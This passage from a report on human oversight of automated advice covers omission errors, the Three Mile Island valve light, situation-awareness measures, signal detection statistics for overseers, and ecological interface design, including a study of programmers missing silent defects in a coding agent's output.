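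People who read only one side's arguments rated their information as highly as the control group did (a difference of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1) and were slightly more confident in their recommendation (71 against 65 out of 100). But the missing arguments strongly affected what they recommended. In the control group 55% recommended merging, compared with roughly 88% of those who read only the arguments for it and 23% of those who read only the arguments against.

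The rating is imprecise because it combined the amount of information with whether it was relevant, believable, important and trustworthy. Three good arguments can have all four of those qualities even if three others are missing. Participants weren't wholly complacent, since every group said it still had questions. The result on confidence is harder to discount, although a one-sided article does make a choice look easier.

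After reading the other side's arguments, most people kept their first recommendation, but enough changed their minds that the groups recommended a merger about as often as the control group. This contradicted the researchers' prediction that people would cling to their first recommendation, and it is good news for designers. Supplying the missing information largely undid the effect of leaving it out, at least on a topic where people had no fixed opinions.

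### Problems the automation does not report

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (commission errors) or to miss problems because the automation did not report them (omission errors). Omission errors are harder to guard against because there is no faulty output to reject.

In the late 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that announced events needing a response, but it did not announce a few that the gauges plainly showed. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without it. Both groups could see the gauges, but those with the aid had apparently come to assume that all was well when it announced nothing.

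These figures give a rough idea of how complete an aid has to be. If people respond to every event the aid announces but miss 41% of those it doesn't, the aid does more harm than good once it leaves out more than about 7% of events (0.03 / 0.41), because without it they would miss only 3% of all events. Most of the out-of-distribution detectors discussed earlier miss a far larger share of unfamiliar inputs. The 7% threshold doesn't transfer directly, since it would be higher for a task that people do badly on their own, such as spotting an unfamiliar scan. But an overseer who assumes an input is familiar because it wasn't flagged is making the same mistake as the students.

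### The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a missing measurement helped turn a minor fault at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania into a serious accident. Shortly after 4 a.m., pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened, as designed, to let some of it out. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open.

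A light in the control room went off when the valve's electric power went off. This showed that the system had commanded the valve to close, but nothing on the panel directly showed whether the valve had moved. The operators took the unlit light to mean that the valve was shut. In this report's terms, the valve's position was a blind spot, and an especially deceptive one because the panel appeared to have an indicator for it. Similarly, a tool call can return "ok" without returning any data.

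Over the next 100 minutes, more than a third of the cooling system's water escaped. The operators had indirect evidence of this. The pipe leading from the valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the pipe often ran at nearly 200°F because of a small leak, and the shift supervisor thought the extra heat was there because the valve had opened briefly. At 4:11, an alarm indicated that water was collecting on the floor of the reactor building, but the operators didn't connect it with the valve.

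Another reading misled the operators. The water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the system under pressure, and their training had taught them to worry about overfilling it. So they cut the emergency water supply from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The level was rising because water in the reactor was turning to steam and pushing the remaining water into the tank. The panel showed temperature and pressure, but not that together they meant the water was boiling. Ecological displays aim to make such inferences easier by drawing these physical relations on the screen.

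Closing a backup valve could have stopped the leak at any time, but the operators didn't close it until 6:22, after two hours and 22 minutes. Accounts differ on why they closed it then. In one, an engineer from the reactor's supplier asked over the telephone whether it was shut. In another, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it. One operator also testified that they had run out of other ideas. If either of the first two accounts is right, the idea came from someone who had not spent two hours looking at the light.

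Closing the valve stopped the leak, but at least a few fuel rods had already ruptured, and the operators didn't turn the emergency water back up for almost another hour. By 6:48, as much as two thirds of the core was above the water. The core was severely damaged, although the radiation that escaped had a negligible effect on people's physical health. The light was one of several causes. The operators were poorly trained, the procedure for a stuck valve was unclear, and the regulator and the reactor's supplier had failed to pass on lessons from a similar incident in 1977. More than 100 alarms also went off in the first minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The core would have survived even with the valve open if the operators had left the emergency water running.

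### Expertise, feedback and prompts

Experts can also miss what a display leaves out. Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the fault-tree experiment with professional car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average, and the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. They certainly knew that ignitions fail, so they must have had trouble using that knowledge when the tree didn't mention it. Licensed operators made a similar mistake at Three Mile Island. Expertise probably helps more when it includes a fixed routine for checking what should be present, but neither case tested that.

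Feedback did no better in Enke's experiments. One group first completed six practice rounds and learned the correct answer after each pair, yet neglected the hidden numbers as much as the others did. The feedback didn't show what caused their errors, so they may have attributed them to chance. Overseers often get even less feedback, since they may never find out that a case went wrong. Discussion may not help much either. In Enke's earlier experiments, people who saw two other participants' estimates rarely changed their own.

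An explicit hint worked better. When Enke told participants, in the instructions and on the screen, to pay attention to the numbers they weren't shown, the median neglect score fell from 0.50 to 0.10. The mean fell only to 0.30, so the hint seems to have nearly eliminated neglect in the typical answer but left a sizeable minority of answers far off.

Overseers may benefit less from such a hint than Enke's participants, who knew how many numbers were hidden and what they could be, and so could fill the gap once they remembered it. A doctor who reads "some information may be missing" can't do that. The students with the shortened fault trees had a comparable warning, along with a line for "all other problems", and still made mistakes. Prompts that name particular facts a model never receives are more promising.

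### What this requires of a display

The fault-tree results suggest that a display should name each missing item and leave its place empty. A general disclaimer resembles the "all other problems" line, which the students largely neglected. If an empty place is labelled "potassium: not received", overseers don't have to think of potassium themselves.

The display should also state what the missing item could change. Enke's control group provides some evidence for this. Those participants saw a typical value in place of each hidden number, and 80% of them consistently gave the correct estimate, a higher share than among participants given the hint. However, they couldn't tell the typical values from real ones. This did no harm when they were estimating an average, but it would be dangerous for a doctor choosing a treatment, because a risk displayed as 21% could really be 12% or 55%. The screen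 should mark the value as missing and show the range of possible results.

| What the overseer sees | What the display could show instead |
|---|---|
| A light that goes off when the valve's power does | Close command sent. Valve position: not measured. If open, the reactor is losing coolant. |
| A scan report with no mention of earlier scans | Earlier scans: 0 of 2 received. Growth since the last scan: cannot assess. |

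*Task I.D*, part of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's work on control rooms, discusses an indicator that shows when a safety system is bypassed or can't operate. It suggests this could help prevent errors such as leaving a valve in the wrong position after maintenance.

Even a correct indicator helps only if operators see it. At Three Mile Island, two closed valves blocked the emergency water to the steam generators for the first eight minutes of the accident. Each valve had a light that showed it was closed, but a maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. The delay made little difference to the outcome, but it added to the confusion.

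A screen full of empty places could hide the important gaps, just as 100 alarms hid the useful ones. Designers can limit the number of empty places by testing how much each missing value could change the result. If a missing test could only raise a patient's predicted risk from 20% to 22%, a small mark beside the result is probably enough. If it could move the predicted risk across the threshold for treatment, the gap belongs next to the prediction, where the doctor will see both.

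## Measuring whether an overseer notices the gap

A doctor can read "potassium: not received" and still treat the prediction beside it as if it were based on complete data. To find out whether a display prevents this, researchers must measure what overseers know about the gap as well as what they decide. An overseer who rejects a faulty output may have noticed the gap, or may distrust the system and reject many of its outputs.

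### Three levels of situation awareness

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. These are the three levels of a model that the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 reviews of ways to measure it, all of which referred to her definition.

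Suppose a hospital system estimates every four hours how likely each patient is to deteriorate. One patient's result for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, never arrived. The system filled in a normal value and rated the patient's risk as low. A researcher could write one question for each level:

| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which of this patient's results did the system not receive? | Lactate |
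| Comprehension | Could that result change the patient's rating from low to high? | Yes |
| Projection | If the patient's lactate rises and the result still doesn't arrive, will the next rating reflect the rise? | No |

An overseer can answer the first question correctly but not the other two. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference when 30 people worked alongside a four-legged robot in a mock search and rescue. Half used a phone app and half used augmented-reality glasses that presented the same information. The glasses improved people's perception of the robot, but not their understanding of what it was doing or their predictions of what it would do next. They also didn't improve awareness of the room at any level. Eye tracking suggested that people wearing the glasses no longer had to look at a map, but gave that attention to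 the virtual graphics instead. A prominent gap notice could have a similar effect if overseers study the notice and neglect the rest of the case.

For testing a display, the model's three levels are mainly a guide to writing questions, and they can serve that purpose even if the mind doesn't work in three stages. Critics of the model argue that "situation awareness" is only a label for many different mental processes, or that awareness belongs to a whole team and its tools.

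### Freezing the task, interrupting it, or asking for a rating

Endsley also devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher runs a simulation, freezes it at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks questions like the three above. The researcher then scores the answers against the simulation's true state. Moens and colleagues recommend waiting at least three minutes before the first freeze, leaving three to six minutes between freezes, and keeping each freeze under two minutes. Each freeze should include about 10 to 15 questions on a wide range of subjects, so that people can't prepare for a particular subject.

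The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) measures awareness while the task keeps running and the screens stay visible. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, used it with air traffic controllers in a simulator. A telephone line rang, the controller picked up when ready, and the researcher asked a question and timed the answer. Controllers took almost 10 seconds to pick up and another 4 seconds to answer. A fast answer counts as a sign of awareness, even if the controller had to glance at the screen. Durso and colleagues argue that knowing where to find an aircraft's call sign can be as good as remembering it.

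The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) relies on people's own ratings. In the version that Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, describe, people give ten ratings from 1 to 7 after the task. Three ratings concern their understanding of the situation (U), three the demands on their attention (D), and four the attention they had available (S). The score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply:

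SART = U − (D − S)

This is a poor way to test a gap notice, as an invented example shows. A doctor who doesn't know that the lactate result is missing finds the case simple and gives ratings that add up to U = 17, D = 8 and S = 20, for a score of 17 − (8 − 20) = 29. With a notice on the screen, the same doctor realises that the case is less clear than it looked and gives U = 14, D = 12 and S = 20, for a score of 22. The score falls by 7 even though the doctor knows more about the situation.

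### How valid the three measures are

Moens and colleagues conclude that SAGAT has the best evidence behind it. It detected an expected difference in awareness 94% of the time in 64 studies that used it as intended, and 85.5% of the time across all 152 studies, some of which took shortcuts such as freezing the task only once or combining all the answers into one score. SPAM detected expected differences in 64% of studies.

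These percentages come from reviews by Endsley, who has an interest in how SAGAT performs. This is less of a worry because the reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. But the "expected" differences are ones that researchers predicted, so when a measure doesn't find a difference, there may not have been one.

The evidence for SART is much weaker. Most studies have found no significant correlation between it and either SAGAT or SPAM, and self-ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload more than knowledge. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), a study of people remotely assisting automated vehicles, SART scores fell when participants had to do a second task. The second task may have reduced their actual awareness, so this result alone doesn't show that SART measured something other than awareness.

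Wattearachchi and colleagues compared SART and SAGAT in a study where 31 people guided a swarm of simulated robots towards a target. People with higher SAGAT scores tended to finish with their robots closer to the target (a correlation of −0.61 with distance), while SART scores had no significant relation to distance. The researchers focused on people's second attempts, partly because these had produced more significant correlations, so the true correlation is probably weaker than −0.61.

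### Memory, intrusion and circularity

SAGAT blanks the screens before asking questions, so an overseer who noticed the gap may still answer wrongly because of poor memory. Endsley replies that her review found no relation between SAGAT scores and working memory. SPAM avoids this problem by leaving the screens on, but a doctor who had never thought about a missing input, such as lactate, can then look for it after hearing the question. A quick answer therefore shows that the screen is easy to read, but not that the doctor would have looked without a prompt.

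Both methods also interrupt the work. In Endsley's review, SPAM worsened performance or increased workload in 6 of 15 studies, whereas none of 11 studies found such an effect for SAGAT. Some people still find SAGAT's freezes disruptive, and the care of real patients can't be paused. Moens and colleagues add that the questions may change what people notice later, even if their performance stays the same.

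This last objection is especially serious for gaps, because an overseer who is asked about a missing result learns that results can go missing. The question could work like the hint that made Enke's participants consider the hidden numbers. Researchers can make the hint less obvious by mixing in many questions about other things. They can also wait to ask until the overseer has decided the case, which protects that decision but not later ones.

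The charge of circularity comes up most often after accidents. If investigators say that operators missed an open valve because they had lost situation awareness, and their only evidence is that the operators missed the valve, they have explained nothing and may have blamed the operators for a bad display. SAGAT and SPAM partly escape this objection because they measure what people know separately from what they do. For example, a doctor can correctly answer that the lactate result is missing and still accept the low rating.

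Researchers also validate the measures in a somewhat circular way. SAGAT follows Endsley's model, and researchers often judge other measures by whether they agree with SAGAT. Experts also choose the questions, so a high score only means that people were aware of what the experts thought to ask about. If the design team doesn't realise that the system lacks a certain fact, the test won't include a question about it.

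### Awareness is a weak guide to performance

Even a valid measure of awareness can't replace a measure of oversight. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022), in *The validity of situation awareness for performance*, combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance (0.26²). The plausible range for a single result ran from −0.15 to 0.60. A newer analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), describes the association as moderate. Either way, a display that improves awareness may not improve decisions much.

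Durso and colleagues tested the link more directly by planting errors. Twelve experienced controllers handled simulated traffic while actors playing pilots and an assistant made mistakes on cue. For example, a pilot would repeat an instruction incorrectly, or the assistant would enter a wrong route to Kansas City. The controllers noticed 50% of the errors when working alone and 54% when working with the assistant. In a separate scenario without planted errors, the same controllers rated their own situation awareness at an average of 45 out of 51.

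None of the three measures predicted how many errors a controller would notice when working alone. In the scenario with the assistant, answers to the SAGAT questions about the present accounted for 20% of the variation in how many errors controllers noticed. The SPAM answers did not predict this number, but controllers who took longer to pick up the telephone had noticed more errors, perhaps because they were reluctant to look away from the traffic.

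The controllers who answered more SAGAT questions about the present correctly also left more work unfinished at the end, while those who did better on questions about the future left less. Twelve people are too few for firm conclusions, but the results give researchers good reason to score each level of awareness separately, and to plant errors and record who catches them instead of predicting this from awareness scores.

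### Telling faulty outputs from sound ones

In a test with planted faults, counting how many each display helps people catch is misleading by itself, because an overseer can catch every fault by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory therefore uses two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty outputs that overseers reject. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that they reject.

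The theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion. Sound outputs vary around a low average and faulty ones around a higher average, with both forming bell curves of the same width. The overseer rejects an output when suspicion passes a certain threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

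d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that overseers can't tell faulty outputs from sound ones at all. The criterion has its own formula:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that overseers lean towards accepting outputs, and a negative c means that they lean towards rejecting them.

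Suppose researchers test two displays and get these results:

| | Hits | False alarms | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 60% | 20% | 0.25 | −0.84 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Display B | 80% | 42% | 0.84 | −0.20 | 1.04 | −0.32 |

Users of display B catch 80% of faults, a third more than users of display A, but they are only readier to reject outputs, not better at telling faulty ones from sound ones. If users of display A lowered their threshold for rejection until they also caught 80% of faults, their false alarm rate would rise to about 40%, roughly the same as for display B. A designer could probably get that result from display A by telling users to be more suspicious. A report that gave only the hit rates would therefore make display B look much better than display A when it doesn't help users tell faulty outputs from sound ones.

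Display B may still be the right choice. In 100 cases with 10 faults, its users would catch 8 faults, compared with 6 for display A, but they would also reject about 38 sound outputs, compared with 18. Oversight accuracy would be 60% with display B and 78% with display A. Display B is still better if missing a fault does more than about ten times as much harm as rejecting a sound output, which could easily be true of a missed heart attack. d′ is useful because it measures how well the display helps people tell faulty outputs from sound ones, separately from this judgment about harm.

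The calculation needs a fair number of cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases per display, the margin of error on the difference in d′ would be about ±0.5, so the gap of 0.05 between A and B could easily be chance. d′ also can't be calculated for an overseer who catches every fault, because z(1) is infinite. Researchers usually add half a case to each count to avoid this.

### Programmers who checked and still missed the defect

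*Looks Fine to Me*, from October 2026, applies the method of planted faults to AI agents. In the main experiment, 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks. For two others, its code had a silent defect but passed the automatic checks. For the remaining two, the code visibly failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

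In one task, the agent had to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but the faulty code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the error. A programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen it at once, because the total should have been zero.

The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. They rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they missed. Their confidence was hardly any higher for the defects they fixed, averaging 4.30 in the first round of tasks, compared with 4.12 for missed defects.

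The paper states that participants readily identified the visible failures, but it gives no detection rate for them and no confidence ratings for either visible failures or correct code. It also doesn't report the false alarm rate, which is how often people wrongly rejected correct code. Readers therefore can't calculate d′ from the hit rate it does report, or distinguish an excellent overseer from a programmer who distrusted all of the agent's work.

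The paper's most useful idea is to distinguish three things that people call oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading the code or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. The researchers followed each silent defect through a series of stages to see where these came apart:

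| Stage | Silent defects that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The programmer did more than the required check | 65 |
| The programmer examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The programmer produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| The programmer recognised the defect | 30 |
| The programmer fixed it | 26 |

Programmers fixed another two defects by other routes. The largest drop came between the first two stages, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. Counting checks would have classed nearly all of them as active overseers. A display could help by showing people the relevant evidence, but in 9 of the 35 cases where programmers had such evidence, they still did not fix the defect.

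Ratings of thoroughness were more informative than ratings of confidence. Thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 when people fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They worked best for comparing tasks done by the same person, since people use rating scales differently. People also spent longer on tasks in which they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), though some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable indicators.

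The share of defects that people fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the result of a test with only one kind of fault could depend heavily on which fault was chosen. After the programmers saw their results from the first three tasks, their success rate rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence stayed about the same. Every participant got this feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

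Task order may also matter. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so this is only weak evidence that a visible failure makes people alert for a short time.

### A test of whether a notice works

All these defects were in the agent's output, and none came from a missing input. A test of gap notices needs one further distinction, because a missing input doesn't always make the output wrong. If the absent lactate result would have been normal, the low rating is correct. Researchers should therefore prepare cases of four kinds, for which they know both the complete data and the right answer:

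| | Sound output | Faulty output |
|---|---|---|
| **No gap** | Shows how often overseers reject good work | Shows whether overseers relax when they see no notice |
| **Planted gap** | Shows whether the notice leads to needless rejections | Shows whether the notice helps overseers catch the fault |

The test needs faulty outputs without a gap. Students with a computer aid missed many events that it didn't announce, and doctors might similarly start to treat a screen without a notice as a guarantee that the output is correct. For the same reason, the system should leave a few of the planted gaps unmarked, since real detectors miss some.

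The researchers should randomly assign overseers to three groups. The first, the control group, sees no notice. The second sees a general reminder that information may be missing. The third sees a specific notice, such as "Lactate: not received. A high result would change this rating to high risk." If the second and third groups do equally well, the benefit comes from general caution rather than the specific information. Each overseer should get the cases in a different random order, so that one obvious gap doesn't put everyone on guard for the same later cases.

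For each patient, the overseer first decides whether to accept the rating, change it, or get the missing result before deciding. Researchers should count the third choice separately, because ordering the test can be sensible even when the rating turns out to be correct. The screen goes blank only after the overseer has chosen, and questions then test noticing ("Which results, if any, were missing?") and understanding ("How could that result change the rating?"). The first question should also follow cases with no gap, so that researchers can calculate a false alarm rate and a d′ for noticing as well as one for decisions. Some overseers in each group should get no questions until their last case. If they decide differently from the others, the questions have influenced the decisions.

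Keeping the measures separate shows designers what to repair:

| Result, compared with no notice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Noticing does not improve | Overseers don't see the notice or don't read it |
| Noticing improves but understanding does not | The notice doesn't make clear what the gap could change |
| Understanding improves but decisions do not | Overseers lack the time, the authority or a way to get the missing result |
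| Hits and false alarms both rise and d′ stays the same | The notice makes overseers more suspicious of everything |

Such a test has to be fairly large. If the rates were close to those for displays A and B, researchers would need about 640 judgments of faulty outputs and 640 of sound ones in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 in d′ between two groups. If each overseer judged 10 faulty and 10 sound outputs, each group would need about 64 overseers, and in practice somewhat more, because judgments by the same person tend to be alike.

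Half of the outputs in that plan are faulty, far more than most overseers would see at work. People who find many faults are likely to grow more suspicious, so the hit and false alarm rates from the test won't carry over directly to a hospital where 1 output in 50 is faulty. The difference in d′ should carry over better. A smaller follow-up with few faults could show whether overseers still read the notice after a long run of sound outputs.

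## Ecological displays that tie each conclusion to its source

A notice such as "lactate: not received" appears only if software has detected the gap. At Three Mile Island, the operators would have had to combine a temperature reading and a pressure reading to realise that the reactor's water was boiling. A graph of temperature against pressure would have shown this as a moving dot, marking the reactor's state, crossing the boiling curve.

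Ecological interface design (EID) is a method for designing displays like this, which makes the constraints and relations of the work visible so that people can recognise problems no designer anticipated. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed it for industrial plants, where each sensor usually had its own indicator and operators combined the readings in their heads. Their paper *Ecological interface design* (1992) starts from three ways people control a system: by practised skill, by rules (such as "if this alarm sounds, close that valve") and by reasoning from knowledge of how the system works. A display should support all three, without making people reason about something they could see at a glance. Reasoning matters most for unexpected gaps, because no rule covers them.

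### Five levels joined by "why" and "how"

Designers begin with an abstraction hierarchy, a model that describes the plant, airspace or patient at five levels. For a tank that supplies water to a boiler, it might look like this:

| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Keep the boiler supplied with water |
| Abstract function | The laws it obeys | Water in minus water out equals the change in the amount stored |
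| Generalised function | The processes that take place | Filling, storing, draining |
| Physical function | The components and what they are doing | A running pump, two open valves, three sensors |
| Physical form | Size, location and appearance | A tank with a floor area of 2 square metres |

A means-ends link is a visible connection between a higher-level conclusion and the lower-level components or data that support it. Following a link upwards shows why something happens, and following it downwards shows how. For example, a pump runs to fill a tank, and the tank supplies a boiler by draining through an outlet valve. The links form a hierarchy that describes how the system works, not how anyone should operate it, so it remains valid if a computer takes over some of the decisions.

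### How a mismatch exposes a bad sensor

Suppose the tank's meters show 10 litres a second flowing in and 6 flowing out. The amount of water should grow by 4 litres a second, which would raise the level by 12 centimetres a minute. But the level gauge shows a rise of only 6 centimetres a minute, or 2 litres a second. The discrepancy is

r = (inflow − outflow) − (floor area × rate of rise) = (10 − 6) − 2 = 2 litres a second

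Each of these three readings would look normal on its own indicator. A display that draws the expected rise beside the actual one makes the discrepancy obvious. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) describes such displays built for DURESS, a simulated process with two reservoirs. Their graphics make the balances of mass and energy stand out.

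The balance shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. The inflow meter may read too high, the outflow meter may read too low, the gauge may be faulty, or the tank may be leaking. The links to other components can narrow this down. If the boiler's own meter shows 8 litres a second arriving, the tank's outflow meter is probably at fault.

Software can also calculate r and raise an alarm. According to Bijsterbosch's *Ecological Interface Design* (2015), control theorists want to automate fault diagnosis completely because people overlook faulty sensors. Proponents of EID reply that the models behind such automation may fail in unforeseen events. A designer can combine the two approaches by having software detect a discrepancy and the display help a person find its cause.

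A more serious worry is that an ecological display's vivid picture of the system could lead people to confuse what the screen shows with what is really happening. Bijsterbosch raises this possibility as well as the opposite one, that the display may help people notice a bad sensor by showing that a constraint is broken.

### Building the solution space diagram

The clearest test of EID with automated advice comes from air traffic control. Controllers keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. For a selected aircraft A, the solution space diagram shows which combinations of heading and speed will keep it clear of the others at the same height. With one other aircraft, B, the construction is as follows:

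1. Draw a circle with a radius of 5 nautical miles around B.
2. From A, draw the two lines that just touch the circle. They form a triangle that points at B.
3. Subtract B's velocity from A's to get A's motion relative to B. If this relative velocity lies inside the triangle, A will come too close unless one of the aircraft changes course or speed.
4. Shift the triangle by B's velocity. Controllers can now compare it directly with A's own velocity, which is what they can change.
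5. Draw two circles around A, one for its minimum speed and one for its maximum. A can only fly at speeds between them.
6. Add a triangle for every other nearby aircraft. The part of the ring that no triangle covers is the solution space.

Suppose A is flying north at 240 knots and B, 30 nautical miles ahead, is flying south at 200 knots. Each side of the triangle makes an angle of arcsin(5/30), or 9.6°, with the line from A to B. A's velocity relative to B is 440 knots straight towards B, so the aircraft are in conflict. If A turns by 18° and keeps its speed, the relative velocity points 9.8° to one side of B, and they pass just over 5 nautical miles apart. Slowing down wouldn't help, because they would still meet head-on. A controller can see all this from the diagram, which has no free area straight ahead but some on either side.

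The triangles also act as means-ends links. Each one points roughly towards the aircraft that causes it, and closer aircraft produce wider triangles. On a crowded screen, though, it becomes hard to match triangles to aircraft by eye.

Radar supplies the aircraft symbols, but the triangles also need information that aircraft broadcast about themselves through a system called ADS-B. If a broadcast position lags behind the radar position, the triangle points to where the aircraft used to be. Field studies have found errors of up to 7.5 nautical miles.

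Such an error can hide most of a conflict zone. Suppose B is 40 nautical miles from A and flying at right angles to the line between them. A lag of 7.5 nautical miles turns the triangle by about 11°, and the triangle is only about 14° wide, so roughly three quarters of the real conflict zone would look free. People can see the error more easily when the aircraft are closer together, but beyond 50 nautical miles they can no longer see it by inspecting the diagram.

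### An experiment with faulty advice

Bijsterbosch, Clark Borst and two colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested whether stronger links would help people notice this kind of error. Their 16 participants were students and staff who already knew the diagram, but none was a professional controller. All of them saw the triangles, but eight had to match them to aircraft by eye. For the other eight, clicking a triangle also highlighted its aircraft, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle.

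The participants supervised a computer that occasionally advised them how to resolve a conflict or direct an aircraft to its exit point. If they did not accept or reject the advice within 30 seconds, the computer would carry it out. Each person completed four scored scenarios, covering simple and complex traffic with and without a fault. About 11 aircraft were in the airspace at a time. In the fault scenarios, one aircraft's reported position was 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position, which made three of the four pieces of advice wrong. Participants knew that position errors could occur, but not how many aircraft would have one or what form it would take.

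To count as having diagnosed the fault, participants had to identify the aircraft and explain that its reported position lagged behind. In complex traffic, those with explicit links did this significantly more often. They also rejected more of the bad advice, but not significantly more. The full pattern was mixed:

| Measure | Effect of explicit links |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing the fault | Better in complex traffic; no significant difference in simple traffic |
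| Rejecting faulty advice | No significant difference |
| Stated agreement with the advice | Lower in simple traffic, with or without a fault |
| Time taken to respond | Longer in simple traffic with a fault |
| Number of diagrams opened | Higher in simple traffic with a fault |
| Perceived workload | No significant difference |

The improvement in diagnosis is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. Each group had only eight people, who saw one fault in each kind of traffic. The p-value was 0.046, so if the links had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur in about one in 22 experiments. The researchers also compared the groups on many measures, which makes it more likely that one such result would occur by chance. The lower agreement in simple traffic is less encouraging, because people with links trusted the advice less even when there was no fault, which looks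 more like general suspicion than a better ability to tell good advice from bad.

How people used the links may have mattered. The quickest method was to click on the triangles near the advised course and then check the few aircraft that lit up. The researchers deliberately didn't teach this, and only three of the eight people with links discovered it. Two of those three rejected nearly all the faulty advice. Most of the others mainly pointed at aircraft one by one, which took more effort. Three people are too few to show that the method works, but designers could easily teach it and test the result.

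### Why people accepted advice to gain control

The experiment's rejection counts were a poor measure of what participants had noticed. Participants could steer an aircraft only after accepting or rejecting the computer's advice about it. Ten of the 16, including most of those with explicit links, therefore accepted advice mainly to unlock the aircraft, then steered it as they thought best.

Accepting advice on a conflict was also less work than rejecting it. Participants who accepted had to give at least one command, to put the aircraft back on course, while those who rejected had to give at least two, because they also had to resolve the conflict themselves. The "accept" button was above the "reject" button, which may also have encouraged acceptance.

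Other participants noticed the fault but mistakenly thought the reported position was off to one side, which would make the advice inefficient but not necessarily unsafe. So they accepted the advice and made a small correction, then had to make more because the real error remained.

The explicit links seem to have given people more ideas about what to do. They could see which other aircraft were involved in a conflict, and they used more commands that changed only speed. Some were frustrated because the aircraft they wanted to move was still locked. The researchers see a dilemma, since showing people many workable solutions makes them less likely to follow the one the computer recommends. For oversight, this matters mainly if the computer's solution is better than the person's.

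A designer can avoid part of the problem by letting users take control without having to agree with the system. If a hospital system makes doctors accept a draft report before they can edit it, its records will show that doctors accepted many reports they thought were wrong. A separate "edit" button would let them take over the draft without endorsing it.

### When software calculates what no sensor measures

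A mismatch can reveal a fault only if the values come from independent sources. Suppose the water tank has no outflow meter, so the software calculates the outflow by subtracting the rise in the tank from the inflow. The true inflow is 10 litres a second, the true outflow is 8, and the tank gains 2. If the inflow meter wrongly shows 12, the software calculates an outflow of 10, and r = (12 − 10) − 2 = 0. The balance will look perfect whatever the inflow meter shows.

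In an experiment published in 2004, Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, each with either a full set of sensors or only the minimum. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and the full set. With the minimum set, performance fell more sharply on the ecological display and ended slightly below that on the conventional diagram, though this final difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that the ecological display lost its advantage when sensors were missing, but it doesn't show that the display became worse than the diagram.

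An earlier dissertation, Reising's *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (1999), suggests a reason. It used a simulated pasteurisation plant to compare values from dedicated sensors with values that software derived from sensors elsewhere in the plant. The ecological display seemed to help people diagnose faults when it used dedicated sensors. With derived values, it still helped them detect problems and reason about them, but their diagnoses were less accurate. On average, neither the ecological display nor the one it was compared with was better for diagnosis or control.

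These results make it important to mark calculated values on the screen, just as imputed values should be marked in a medical record. Both depend on other readings, so they tend to agree with those readings and can't serve as a check on them.

The hierarchy can also help before anyone draws a screen. *Work Domain Analysis of a Pasteurization Plant* uses it to examine what happens when important variables are unreliable or impossible to measure. Designers of an AI system could similarly go through each level and ask what data sources the system would have for each item. Items with no source are blind spots, and the display can't cross-check items with only one.

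### Detection, diagnosis and noise

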